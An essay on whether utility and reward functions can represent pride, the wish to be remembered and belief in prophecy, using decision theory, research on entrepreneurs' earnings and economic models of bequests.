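# Pride, legacy and prophecy as human motives, and whether utility and reward functions can represent them

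## What it means for a utility function to represent a motive

Pride, the wish to be remembered and belief in a prophecy can each lead people to give up money, comfort or safety. A founder who wants her name to outlast her may refuse to sell her company to a buyer who would drop the name. A man may bear pain he could easily escape because a prophecy says he will bear it. Economists and decision theorists usually describe what people want with a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the option a person prefers always has the higher expected number. Engineers who build artificial agents use a related tool, the reward function, which assigns a number to each step of an agent's experience. Writers disagree about whether either kind of function can represent motives like these, partly because they use the word "represent" to mean different things.

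### Instrumental and non-instrumental motives

An instrumental motive is a reason to do something as a means to something else one wants. A non-instrumental motive is a reason to act that does not depend on the act being such a means. The same wish can be either. Suppose Anna and Beth have both founded companies and both want to be famous. Anna wants fame because she has noticed that banks lend to well-known people at lower rates and that good engineers answer their letters. If she could get the loans and the engineers without fame, she would happily stay obscure. Beth would still want her name over the company's door, and would want it there in a hundred years, when she would be dead and could not benefit from a loan.

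Anna and Beth are hard to tell apart by watching them, because both would sit for a newspaper profile and both would pay for a building with their name on it. An observer would need to see them in a situation where fame brings no loans, or where loans come without fame, and most lives contain few such situations. Many real founders presumably have both motives.

Expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, can represent both kinds of motive. It breaks a decision into acts, states of the world that the person cannot control, and outcomes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, preferences among outcomes are non-instrumental and preferences among acts are instrumental. Anna's fame therefore enters the calculation through probabilities, because it makes a solvent company more likely, while Beth's enters through the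 value of the outcome itself. If both women learned tomorrow that banks ignore reputation, Anna would stop courting journalists and Beth would continue.

The man with the prophecy fits this scheme less easily. He seems to be moved by the fact that someone foretold his pain. He does not enjoy the pain, and he may not be trying to make the prophecy come true, which would make his motive instrumental, with the fulfilled prophecy as the end. A utility function can take account of the foretelling only if the modeller counts it as part of the outcome, so that "pain" and "pain that the prophecy spoke of" become two outcomes with different numbers. This re-description of outcomes lets a utility function rank options by an insult or a broken vow as readily as by a sum of money. It also raises the most serious doubt about whether such functions explain anything.

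### Preferences, numbers and risk

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes preferring one option to another as taking it to be more desirable or more choiceworthy. If a person can compare every pair of options on a finite list, and her comparisons never run in a circle, then anyone can number the options so that the ones she prefers have higher numbers. These numbers represent only the order of her preferences, so 1, 2, 300 would represent them as well as 1, 2, 3.

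Order alone does not settle a risky choice, though. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of the probability of each outcome given the act multiplied by that outcome's utility:

EU(A) = Σ P(outcome, given A) × U(outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on expected utility illustrates the formula with a walker who thinks the probability of rain is 0.6 and must decide whether to carry an umbrella. If staying dry with the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry with free hands 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it at home. The distances between utilities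 must therefore be meaningful, and a theory of utility needs some way to determine them.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known answer in 1944, following a suggestion the philosopher Frank Ramsey had made in 1926. They used gambles to measure the distances between outcomes. Take a founder with three possible futures: her company fails; she sells it and is rich but forgotten; or it survives under her name. She likes survival best and failure least. Suppose she finds the sale exactly as good as a gamble with a 3/4 chance of survival and a 1/4 chance of failure. If failure has a utility of 0 and survival a utility of 1, the gamble has a utility of 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, and so does the sale.

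This procedure works only if her preferences hang together, and von Neumann and Morgenstern stated what that requires in four axioms.

- Completeness: for any two options, including gambles, she prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if she likes a first option at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, she likes the first at least as much as the third.
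- Independence: if she prefers one option to another, she still prefers it when both come mixed with the same chance of the same third thing.
- Continuity: for any three options in order of preference, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

Completeness is a stronger requirement than it may seem. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) notes that being equally content with an apple and a banana differs from having no view about how they compare, and the axiom allows only the former. A founder who cannot say how being remembered compares with seeing her children grow up violates it. The usual defence of transitivity is that a person who violates it can lose money for nothing. If she prefers A to C, C to B and B to A, a trader can charge her a small fee for each swap until she holds what she started with and has less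 cash. For independence, Bowling and colleagues give the example of two coins with the same chance of landing heads. One yields an apple on heads, the other a banana, and both yield chocolate on tails. Anyone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer to flip the apple coin, whatever the chance of heads. Continuity guarantees that the founder's break-even point of 3/4 exists, and people who hold something sacred may deny that such a point exists.

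The theorem is that a person's preferences over gambles satisfy these four axioms if and only if there is a function from outcomes to numbers such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. Choosing a zero and a unit makes the function unique. If failure is 1 and survival is 5, the sale is 4, which is again three quarters of the way from failure to survival.

This result does not imply that anybody calculates the numbers. According to Wikipedia's *Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem* (2010), the agent need have no "conscious desire" to maximise the function. The numbers do not measure pleasure either. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick used "utility" for pleasure or happiness, but contemporary decision theorists generally use it for preference. The founder will be dead when her name has outlasted her and will feel nothing about it, yet that outcome can still have the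 highest utility of the three. Nor does the theory require her to be selfish. Morris and Ripstein, in *Practical Rationality and Preference*, observe that interests always belong to a self but may be directed at other people or at just institutions. And since the zero and the unit are arbitrary, nobody can conclude from two people's utilities that one of them wants fame more than the other wants sleep.

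Having a utility function is also different from being describable by one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from several philosophers, including Jean Hampton and Lyle Zynda, that if one theorist can describe an agent as maximising expected utility, another can describe the same agent as failing to do so by attributing stranger degrees of belief to it. Both descriptions match the agent's preferences, so if the maximising description is true, something other than those preferences must make it true.

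### Revealed preference and the charge of emptiness

Early in the twentieth century, according to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto doubted that calling an outcome worth 5 or 500 meant anything, and held that only people's choices gave utility a sound basis. Paul Samuelson later built this view into the theory of revealed preference, in which a person's choices reveal what she prefers. The encyclopedia article *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern* likens von Neumann and Morgenstern's method to Samuelson's. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) finds the same assumption in much of machine learning, where researchers infer a person's utilities more or less directly from what that person does.

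Revealed preference is attractive for studying pride or prophecy because the observer does not have to trust what proud or devout people say about themselves. But it can be criticised as empty, because one can construct a utility function to fit any behaviour. Given the complete record of a man's life, one can define a function over each history (the whole sequence of his observations and actions up to a given time) and each action open to him at that point. The function gives 1 if he took the action and 0 if he did not, so he scored the maximum at every moment of his life. The same method works for a man who decides everything by tossing a coin, and for a thermostat. If "he maximises a utility function" is true of all of these whatever they do, it cannot explain why the man with the prophecy stayed where he was.

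The axioms don't prevent this, because they constrain a person through comparisons among several gambles over the same outcomes. If every moment of a single life counts as a distinct outcome, the same outcome never occurs twice, so no choice in that life can contradict another.

In 1977, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made a related complaint in *Rational fools*. He criticised "definitional egoism", the view that a person always pursues his own utility unless he is inconsistent, because economists have defined utility to make this true. This view reduces rationality to consistency. In a passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces, Sen objects that economists use one preference ordering to represent a person's interests, welfare, view of what he should do and actual choices. He adds that a man with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". Sen would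 rather use several rankings for one person, including one for narrow self-interest, another that allows for sympathy, and another for commitments that may conflict with both.

How damaging is the charge? It succeeds against the bare claim that somebody maximises some utility function or other. It does not succeed against a model that fixes the list of outcomes beforehand, and a well-known case from the French economist Maurice Allais shows the difference. Imagine a hundred tickets, one of which a person will draw. She can have $2,400 whatever the ticket, or she can take a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many people take the certain $2,400. Offer the same people a choice between 34 tickets that pay $2,400 and 33 tickets that pay $2,500, with nothing on the remaining tickets, and many now go for the $2,500. No utilities for sums of money can produce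 both choices. Taking the certain sum requires that

0.34 × u($2,400) > 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0),

once the 66 tickets common to both options drop out, and going for the $2,500 requires exactly the opposite inequality. The claim that people maximise the expected utility of money is therefore false of many people, and a claim that can be false is not empty.

A defender of the theory can rescue it by re-describing an outcome. Winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 may be worse than merely winning nothing, because it brings regret or self-reproach. If the two count as different outcomes, the contradiction disappears. This is quite plausible as psychology, but with each re-description the theory rules out fewer choices, and a modeller who adds a new outcome for every awkward choice ends up with the function of ones and zeros. The same will hold for pride. A model could turn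 out wrong if it adds a single outcome, "accepts money from a man who insulted her", and gives it one fixed number across many offers, but a model that gives each refusal its own indignity could fit any set of choices.

Another way out is to deny that preference is the same thing as choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory, most philosophers and decision theorists regard a preference as a judgement that explains a choice, although revealed preference still has defenders, at least for empirical economics. On this view, the function of ones and zeros falsely implies that the coin-tosser judged each of his acts better than the alternatives. The drawback is that choices are no longer sufficient evidence of preference. We also have to consider what people say and what they would have done had things been slightly different.

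### Reward functions

In reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent learns by trial and error, a reward function assigns a number to each step of the agent's experience. The agent's task is to maximise the expected sum of these numbers, often with later rewards counting for less. A robot in a maze might receive −1 for every step and +100 at the exit, so that the shortest route has the largest total. Unlike a utility function, which can score a whole history at once, a reward function has to build up the score step by step. The computer scientist Richard Sutton conjectured that all goals and purposes can be well described as maximising such a sum. Bowling and colleagues set out to find the exact conditions under which he is right, and these largely concern whether the reward for a step may depend on what came before it.

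### Four questions about any model of a motive

We can ask four separate questions about a utility or reward function proposed for a motive. Does it fit the choices the person has made? Does it predict her future choices? Does it state her reason for choosing? Would it be a safe target for an optimiser, meaning a system that searches for whatever scores highest? Economists often confuse these questions with whether she ought to choose as she does. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* points out that many of economists' generalisations about how people choose are also claims about how they rationally should choose.

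Fit is the easiest of the four to achieve, since the function of ones and zeros fits everybody's choices perfectly. It has some value only when the model is small compared with the number of choices it covers.

Prediction is harder. The function of ones and zeros cannot predict anything, because nobody can fill in its entries until the person has acted. The founder's utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1 do yield predictions. If her advisers put the company's chance of surviving under her name at 80 per cent, with failure as the only alternative, she should refuse the sale, and at 70 per cent she should accept it. An observer can check both predictions. A model may predict her choices correctly without resembling anything in her head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a descriptive use of expected utility theory from a merely predictive one, in which the theory gets the choices right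 but may be wrong about the mechanism. It adds that in many real situations the theory gets the choices wrong as well.

A model can predict a person's choices well and still leave out her reasons. Anna and Beth might assign the same utility to every offer they ever receive, even though Anna wants cheap credit and Beth wants to be remembered. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that preferences and utility functions do not fully capture human motivation. People act for reasons, which they arrive at with the help of thick evaluative concepts, such as "honourable", that both describe a thing and judge it. Someone who turns down money because taking it would be dishonourable has applied a concept to a situation and drawn a conclusion. A low utility for taking the money records that conclusion but not the reasoning behind it. An economist may well reply that the number was only meant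 to record the conclusion, and that seems fair if the aim is to forecast which offers people will accept or refuse. But the number doesn't help predict what the person would do in a case unlike her past choices, because that depends on whether the concept applies there.

An optimiser is liable to find such cases. The founder has only compared ordinary futures, in which a company that survived under her name also made something and employed people. An optimiser told to maximise the probability of the company surviving under her name could do well by keeping an empty shell on the register for ever, or by ruining any competitor who might one day buy it. Her choices gave no evidence against either plan, because nobody had ever offered them to her. Even a model that states her reason correctly may be a poor target if other people have grounds to resist that reason, as they often do with a wish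 for glory. In a wide critical review that does not claim to settle the matter, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that learning a reward function from a person is unsuitable outside narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. For broader uses, they propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected agree on those standards.

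## Founders who give up money to build something of their own

Economists have long suspected that many founders work for something other than money. In *The Theory of Economic Development* (English translation 1934), Joseph Schumpeter thought experience showed that typical entrepreneurs stop only when their strength gives out. If they worked in order to consume, he reasoned, they should slow down once they were rich. By Gossen's law, each further unit of a good satisfies a person less than the one before, so more goods would add little, and founders who kept working would have no leisure to enjoy them.

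He attributed this to three groups of motives. The first is the dream of founding a "private kingdom", and usually a dynasty as well, which he thought appeals most to people with no other route to social distinction. The second is the will to conquer, fight and prove oneself better than others, for which money is mainly a measure of success. The third is the joy of creating things and getting them done. He thought only the first strictly needs private property. A society could in principle find other rewards for conquest and creation, though he complained that social reformers took the difficulty of doing this too lightly.

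Schumpeter also anticipated Sen's criticism, made decades later, that economists' claims about motives are empty. The claim that people act to satisfy their wants is true by definition if every motive counts as a want, so Schumpeter counted only wants that people can satisfy by consuming goods. He denied that founders act to satisfy such wants. However, he offered no measurements, and he said that none of his economic conclusions depended on his psychology of the entrepreneur. Later economists tried to measure founders' motives by how much money they give up.

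### What founders earn

*Does entrepreneurship pay?* (Hamilton, 2000) provides the best-known figure, using a 1984 survey of American households. Most of the self-employed people surveyed started on lower earnings than employees, and their earnings grew more slowly. After ten years in business, the median gap was 35 per cent. Hamilton found that the gap was not explained by less able employees leaving to work for themselves, and concluded that self-employment has large benefits other than money. The median does not reflect the enormous sums that a few founders earn, however, and the result for mean earnings depends on how one measures income.

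Moskowitz and Vissing-Jørgensen (2002), in *The Returns to Entrepreneurial Investment*, studied founders as investors in private equity, which they defined as ownership of any company whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange. Their main source was a survey of about 4,000 American households, carried out four times between 1989 and 1998. About three quarters of all private equity belonged to households that had at least half their wealth in it. Households with their own business had, on average, more than 70 per cent of their private equity in a single company that they helped to run. This was risky, since only about a third of new private firms survived ten years. Theoretical work suggested that such an investor should want a return some ten percentage points a year higher than the stock market's, but private companies returned no more than the stock market.

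Moskowitz and Vissing-Jørgensen then calculated how large a benefit would make up for the ten-point shortfall. For the median entrepreneur, with households weighted by the size of their holdings, it was $460,000, or 143 per cent of the household's annual income. They did not find this absurd, and noted that many financial economists give up substantial amounts of money to stay in universities.

But the puzzle depends on the period. Kartashova (2014), in *Private Equity Premium Puzzle Revisited*, applied the same method to later rounds of the same survey. Private companies earned much higher returns than public ones between 1999 and 2007, and their returns were substantially closer from 2008 to 2010. The missing return in the 1990s therefore seems more likely to reflect an unusually good decade for the stock market than founders' love of owning a company, which would have had to fade around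 1999 and partly recover in 2008.

Recent work with tax records also challenges the earnings gap. In *On the Nature of Entrepreneurship*, Bhandari, Kass and colleagues (2024) followed tens of millions of Americans from 2000 to 2015. Tax records include very high business incomes, which household surveys often miss or cap. By age 55, people who had tried self-employment earned an estimated $134,000 a year on average, compared with $79,000 for comparable people who had mostly stayed in jobs. In the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) conclude that motives other than money play a "limited role" in the choice to become an entrepreneur.

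This conclusion needs qualifying, because the same records contain a large group who look like Hamilton's founders. Among people who had been self-employed for at least twelve of the sixteen years, 57 per cent earned less than employees of the same sex, education, skills and industry. These lower earners received only 16 per cent of the whole group's income. Bhandari and colleagues want to understand the typical dollar of business income, which matters for tax policy, and most of those dollars go to people who did well. A study of founders' motives has to count each person equally, however much they earned.

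A high income does not show that a founder cares only about money. Someone who earns 150 from her company and could earn 100 in a job would choose the company however much or little she valued owning it. Founders driven by what Schumpeter called the will to conquer are presumably among the rich, whose earnings are the weakest evidence of their motives.

### What founders say and what they hold on to

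*Wealth, Tastes, and Entrepreneurial Choice* (Hurst and Pugsley, 2015) draws on the pair's earlier analysis of a survey that asked Americans who were starting businesses for their two main reasons. About half gave at least one reason that had nothing to do with money, such as wanting to be their own boss, setting their own hours or pursuing a passion. Most did not want their businesses to grow, and the median founder wanted at most a few employees. Those who gave reasons other than money were much more likely to want a small firm than those who had started with a new business idea.

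A plumber who wants to choose his own hours has a different motive from Schumpeter's founders, who want to build a kingdom. The answers that Hurst and Pugsley quote are nearly all about independence or enjoyment, and none mentions a dynasty or a name that will last. The survey probably understates such motives, since people may be shy of telling an interviewer that they want to be famous, but it provides no evidence that they are common among small business owners.

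Founders' refusal to give up control may be better evidence of their motives than what they say. Noam Wasserman, in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017), found that American startups tended to be worth less when their founders kept control of the board or stayed on as chief executive. Giving up control can therefore leave a founder with a smaller share of a more valuable company, yet many founders refuse to do it. The comparison does not prove that they give up money for control, since investors may insist on replacing the founder only at companies they expect to become large.

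Luis Gómez-Mejía and colleagues (2007), in *Socioemotional Wealth and Business Risks in Family-Controlled Firms*, studied families who owned olive oil mills in southern Spain. The families could join a cooperative, which reduced the risk to their business but ended their control of the mill. Many chose not to join. Joining was the more cautious choice financially, so these families seem to have accepted a greater risk of losing money to avoid a certain loss of control. We can't tell from this choice alone why they valued control. They could have wanted authority over the mill, jobs for their children or standing in the village.

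Founders can have a commercial reason to name a company after themselves, though doing so seems a plainer sign of pride. Belenzon, Chatterji and Daley (2017), in *Eponymous Entrepreneurs*, found that European firms named after their owners tended to be more profitable than others. They explain the name as a signal that the owner expects to do well. Owners who use their names gain more reputation if the firm does well and lose more if it does badly, so those who expect to do well are more willing to use them. The theory implies a stronger effect for owners with rare names, because customers can connect a rare name to one person, and they found this in their data. A founder might therefore use her name for the same reason Anna wanted fame, to help her business. The finding doesn't rule out pride, since she may also enjoy seeing her name on the company.

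### The fixed-benefit model

Economists usually represent all these motives in the same way. A person's utility is what she gets from her income plus a fixed amount if she owns a business:

U = u(income) + b if she is an owner, and U = u(income) if she is not.

Here b is the utility a founder gets from everything about ownership other than money. In the simplest version, each unit of income is worth one unit of utility. Suppose a founder earns 65 from her company when a job would pay 100. She chooses the company only if 65 + b is at least 100, so b must be at least 35. It could be higher, since she might have stayed even for an income of 20.

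Hurst and Pugsley build their model on this idea, leaving out differences in ability, luck and access to credit so that only the taste for ownership determines who starts a business. Because b, the benefit a person gets from ownership, is the same in every industry and at every size of firm, people with a strong taste for ownership should choose industries where small firms are at the least disadvantage. They should become plumbers and electricians rather than car manufacturers, which is roughly what small business owners do. Someone who finds a job and a business equally attractive must earn less in the business, because the benefit of owning it makes up the difference.

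If extra money matters less the more one has, the model implies that a richer person will give up more income for ownership than a poorer person who values it equally. Suppose that u is the natural logarithm of total income and that two people have the same taste for ownership, b = 0.2. The first has no other income and would leave a job paying 100 for a business paying as little as 82, since ln 100 − 0.2 is about ln 82. The second has the same job but also receives 300 a year from investments. She would accept a fall in total income from 400 to about 327, so she would run a business that paid only 27, giving up 73 where the first would give up 18. The sum a founder forgoes is therefore a poor guide to how strongly she feels about ownership unless one also knows how rich she is. Economists had often inferred that poorer people cannot borrow from the fact that rich people start more businesses,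 but Hurst and Pugsley show that a taste for ownership could produce the same pattern.

It is reasonable to assume that b does not depend on the size of the firm for a plumber who wants to be his own boss, but not for a founder who wants to build a kingdom and would get little satisfaction from a firm of three people. A modeller could let b rise with the size of the firm, but would then need to know which founders want a kingdom.

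### Other explanations for the missing 35

Inferring a benefit of 35 from 65 and 100 also requires the doubtful assumptions that the founder earns what she reports, knows her prospects and has made a permanent choice.

Hurst and Pugsley cite evidence that self-employed people under-report their income to household surveys by about 25 per cent. If the founder's 65 is only three quarters of what she earns, her true income is about 87 and the benefit falls from 35 to 13. Self-employed people under-report even more to the tax authorities. When Bhandari and colleagues corrected the incomes of sole proprietors for this, the share of long-term self-employed people earning less than their peers fell from 57 to 37 per cent, and they expect that correcting other owners' incomes would lower it further. Employers' contributions to pensions and health insurance have the opposite effect, because they make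 a job that pays 100 in wages worth more than 100. Bhandari and colleagues estimate that including these contributions would change the result of the comparison for few people.

Overconfidence alone could explain why some founders give up money. Suppose a company has an even chance of success, and pays its founder 130 a year if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Her expected income is 65. If she believes her chance of success is 0.8, she expects 0.8 × 130 = 104, and will leave a job paying 100 even if she does not care about ownership. In a 1988 survey that Moskowitz and Vissing-Jørgensen cite, 72 per cent of entrepreneurs put their chance of success at 0.8 or higher and a third considered it certain. Only 5 per cent thought their odds were worse than those of similar businesses.

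A taste for risk does less to explain the gap in earnings than the puzzle about returns, where founders accepted more risk for no extra return. A person who does not mind risk will accept wild swings in income without asking for a higher average, but she still has no reason to take an average of 65 over a certain 100. She would have to enjoy the gamble itself, or at least a small chance of a very large prize. Founders' returns do offer such a chance, but Moskowitz and Vissing-Jørgensen point out that an investor can buy similar chances more easily in the options market, without running a company.

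Then there is the option to go back. Gustavo Manso argued in 2016 that comparing founders with employees in a single year misses the value of trying an idea and dropping it if it fails. Imagine a founder who will earn 65 a year for two years while she finds out whether her idea works. With a probability of one quarter it does, and she earns 200 a year for the next eight years. Otherwise she returns to her job at 100. Over the ten years she can expect

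2 × 65 + 8 × (¼ × 200 + ¾ × 100) = 1,130,

compared with 1,000 if she had never left. She comes out ahead without any love of ownership, yet a survey in her second year would record an income of 65 and attribute 35 to that love.

Tax records partly fit this account. In an earlier version of their paper, Bhandari and colleagues (2023) found that young founders were much more likely than older ones to give up self-employment, as you would expect if they were finding out whether it suited them. They also built a model in which founders learn about their ability and spend time gathering customers. Without the learning, the model could not explain why some people ran a business for five years and then went back to a job, since people who already knew their ability would have decided sooner.

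The option to return to a job best explains low earnings in new businesses, though, and Hamilton's 35 per cent gap was among people who had been in business for ten years. Someone still earning 65 after a decade has had time to discover that her idea will not make her rich. Overconfidence is a weak explanation for the same reason, unless founders can stay overconfident after seeing ten years of accounts. Under-reporting could still explain some of the gap, because an owner can hide income in her tenth year as easily as in her first. Most likely, the true benefit of owning a business is well below 35 for many founders and nothing for some, while a substantial minority give up money for years because they prefer to own a business.

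### What the number 35 hides

Suppose none of the rival explanations applies to three founders. Each earns 65, could earn 100 in a job, and values her company at 35 beyond its income. One wants independence, another wants to be remembered, and the third is proud of having proved wrong the people who said she would fail. The fixed-benefit model represents all three identically, despite their different motives.

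A buyer offers each of them 90 a year for life. In one version, she keeps running the company as she likes, but the buyer takes her name off it. In the other, the name stays, but she takes orders from a new chief executive. She stops being an owner in both versions, so the model deducts the 35. Because 90 is less than 65 + 35, it predicts that all three will refuse either version. Their reasons suggest that not all of them would.

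| What she values | Name goes, she keeps control | Name stays, she loses control |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Accepts | Refuses |
| Being remembered | Refuses | Accepts |
| Pride in having won | Depends on what the sale would show | Depends on what the sale would show |

The independent founder gets 90 + 35 = 125 from the first version, since she keeps everything she cared about. The founder who wants people to remember her gets the same 125 from the second, if she trusts the buyer to keep its word after her death. For the proud founder, the terms may matter less than who is offering. She might accept either version from a company she admires, because the sale may be the proof of success she wanted. She might refuse both from a rival who once laughed at her, even for twice the money.

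The obvious repair is to divide b into parts. Leaving pride aside, these are i, the value a founder puts on independence, and r, the value she puts on keeping her name on the company. Her decision to start the company shows only that i + r is at least 35, which is true if i is 35 and r is 0, or if i is 0 and r is 35. An observer can learn more from the offers. If she would lose her name but keep control, she should accept when 90 + i is at least 65 + i + r, which means r is no more than 25. By the same reasoning, she should accept the second version, where she keeps her name but loses control, when i is no more than 25. A founder with an i of 20 and an r of 15 would take either offer, but would refuse 90 from a buyer who wanted both her name and her control. This divided model improves on a single number because it predicts new choices and could turn out wrong.

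It still assumes that the parts add up, and founders may not think that way. A founder may want her name on a company only while it makes things she is not ashamed of. If the buyer kept the name and used it to sell shoddy goods, she might wish he had taken it down. The value she places on keeping the name would then be positive or negative depending on what the company did, so no fixed value of r would describe her. To predict her answer to the buyer, an observer would have to know what she thinks would disgrace her name, and the observer can't learn that from her decision to earn 65 instead of 100.

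## People who want to be remembered after they die

A founder who gives up money so that people will remember her after she dies is paying for something she will never see. Achilles makes a famous choice of this kind in Homer's *Iliad*. He can stay at Troy, die young and win lasting fame, or sail home to a long life without it, and he chooses to stay. Doubts about this choice appear as early as the *Odyssey*, where his ghost tells Odysseus that he would rather be alive as a poor man's farmhand than be king of all the dead.

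A modern equivalent is a woman of seventy who gives a university $10 million for a library with her name over the door. She will enjoy the opening ceremony and the thought of students reading there in a hundred years. If those pleasures are all she wants, she is buying something for herself while she is alive. Her motive is puzzling if she wants the library to be there in a hundred years and would not settle for believing that it will be.

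Economists have mostly studied this puzzle through bequests. A person who leaves money at her death could have spent it, and she gets nothing back for it afterwards.

### Four models of a bequest

In the simplest model, a person values the sum she leaves behind, whoever receives it. If c is what she spends on herself and b is what she leaves, then

U = u(c) + v(b).

*To Leave or Not to Leave* (Kopczuk and Lupton, 2007) models a person for whom every dollar she leaves is worth the same fixed amount, α, while each further dollar she spends is worth less than the one before. If she knew she was in the last period of her life, she would spend until another dollar of spending was worth exactly α, and leave the rest. Kopczuk and Lupton estimate that people with a bequest motive reach this point at about $48,000 of spending over two years, in 1996 prices. A woman with $40,000 for her last two years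 would therefore spend it all, and a woman with $100,000 would leave about $52,000. Because people don't know when they will die, the full model weights the value of her spending at each age by the probability that she is alive, and the value of the wealth she leaves by the probability that she dies at that age. The model therefore gives value to something that happens after she can no longer experience anything.

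Robert Barro proposed in 1974 that parents care about how well their children's lives go:

U(parent) = u(c) + δ × U(child),

where δ is the weight a parent gives to the child's utility. The child cares about the grandchild in the same way, so the family behaves like one person who lives for ever. Barro drew a surprising conclusion about government debt. If the government gives a parent $1,000 today and will tax her children to pay for it, she should simply add the $1,000 to her bequest, so that nobody in the family spends more or less than before. By the same logic, she should leave more to a child who earns less.

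James Andreoni's 1990 model of "warm glow" concerns gifts to a shared cause, such as a library. A donor may care about G, the total that the library receives, and also about g, the part that comes from her:

U = U(x, G, g),

where x is the money she keeps. Suppose a donor has 100 and cares only about the total, with U = ln x + ln G. If nobody else gives, she does best by giving 50. If others give 40, she needs to give only 30, and if others give 100, she gives nothing. A donor who cares only about her own part, with U = ln x + ln g, gives 50 in all three cases. She gets her warm glow from giving, however little difference the gift makes.

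Douglas Bernheim, Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers argued in 1985 that a bequest can be a means of influence. Parents get visits and help from children who hope to inherit, and can threaten to leave the money to someone else:

U = u(c, a), where a is the attention that the prospect of a bequest brings.

This motive is instrumental, and it presents no puzzle about death, because the parent receives everything she wants while she is alive.

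None of the four formulas contains the donor's name. To represent the woman with the library, a modeller would have to add an outcome such as "people in a hundred years know that she gave it". To help identify her motive, the modeller could ask whether she would still give if the university insisted that the gift be anonymous, or if she learned that another donor would pay for the same library if she did not.

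| What she values | The gift must be anonymous | Another donor would pay anyway |
|---|---|---|
| The sum she leaves | Gives as much | Gives as much |
| The welfare of those who benefit | Gives as much | Gives less or nothing |
| Warm glow | Gives as much, if the glow does not depend on praise | Gives as much |
| Influence while she is alive | Gives nothing | Gives only if the others still want her money |
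| Being remembered | Gives nothing | Gives, and may offer more to keep the other name off the door |

The last column shows the sharpest difference between wanting to be remembered and wanting to do good. A donor who cares only about students should be relieved to hear of a rival donor, since she can keep her money or spend it on something else they need. If she wants to be remembered, the news should disappoint her, because the rival may take her place. Real donors may well have both motives and could feel both relieved and disappointed.

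### Who saves for a bequest

In work from 1987 and 1989, Michael Hurd looked for a bequest motive by comparing old people who had children with those who did not. He assumed that only parents save in order to leave a bequest. Parents spent their wealth faster than childless people, and Hurd estimated that the motive was too weak to matter.

Kopczuk and Lupton dropped his assumption and followed the spending of 1,126 single, retired Americans, nearly all over seventy, between 1995 and 2000. They assumed that some of these people had a bequest motive and others did not, and inferred the size of each group from differences in spending among people with similar incomes, wealth and life expectancy. They estimated that about three quarters had the motive, and that it reduced spending by about 25 per cent on average. It had almost no effect on people with little wealth, who needed their money to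 live on. The estimated probability of having the motive was 79 per cent for people with children and 63 per cent for people without, but the difference was only marginally significant.

The figure for childless people is hard to square with the idea that people leave bequests simply to look after their children. Kopczuk and Lupton also tested whether parents were more likely to have the motive if their children were poorer, which would suggest concern for the children's welfare, or lived within ten miles, which might suggest a wish for visits. Both estimates were in the expected direction, but neither was statistically significant. Earlier studies that they review also give Barro's model little support. In one of these, from 1997, Joseph Altonji, Fumio Hayashi and Laurence Kotlikoff found that parents do not adjust their gifts to changes in their children's income in the way the model requires.

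The remaining model, which is the simplest, assumes that people want to have something left when they die. It describes what they do but gives little reason for it. A childless man who leaves $200,000 may want a college to remember him, or he may have enjoyed the status of being rich and never found a reason to give it up. Kopczuk and Lupton acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a bequest motive from a desire to hold wealth for status.

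### Saving for heirs or for a nursing home

Fear of medical costs creates a similar problem. A woman of eighty who keeps $200,000 in the bank may intend it for her nephew, or she may be saving it for a nursing home and be content for him to inherit whatever she doesn't need. Because the same money serves both purposes, we can't tell how much she cares about him by watching her save.

Kopczuk and Lupton have some evidence that medical costs do not explain their result. People with private health insurance, who had less to fear from those costs, were no less likely to spend as if they had a bequest motive, and people who expected high medical costs were no more likely to do so. Among people with similar wealth and expected medical costs, those who spent less also thought they were more likely to leave a bequest. The last comparison is weaker than it looks, because anyone who spends less, for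 whatever reason, can expect to have more left over.

In *The Joy of Giving or Assisted Living?*, Ameriks, Caplin and colleagues (2007) concluded that strong bequest motives and strong precautionary motives explain low spending in retirement equally well. They therefore used what they call a strategic survey, which asked people about hypothetical situations designed to separate the two. If a woman has to divide a prize between a fund that can pay only for her own care and a fund that can go only to her heirs, her choice shows how she weighs one against the other. Her bank balance can't show this, because the same savings can serve both purposes.

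Ameriks and colleagues found that strong bequest motives were too common for economists to ignore, as many had been doing. The same was true of people's reluctance to depend on the care that the American government pays for when they run out of money, which the researchers first called "Medicaid aversion" and then, in the version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2011, "public care aversion". Respondents to such a survey give up no real money, so a person who likes to think of herself as generous may leave more to her imaginary heirs than she would to her real ones. Her answers also don't show why she wants to leave a bequest. She might put everything in the heirs' fund because she loves her nephew, or because she wants him to tell his children about her.

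### Asking people to think about their legacy

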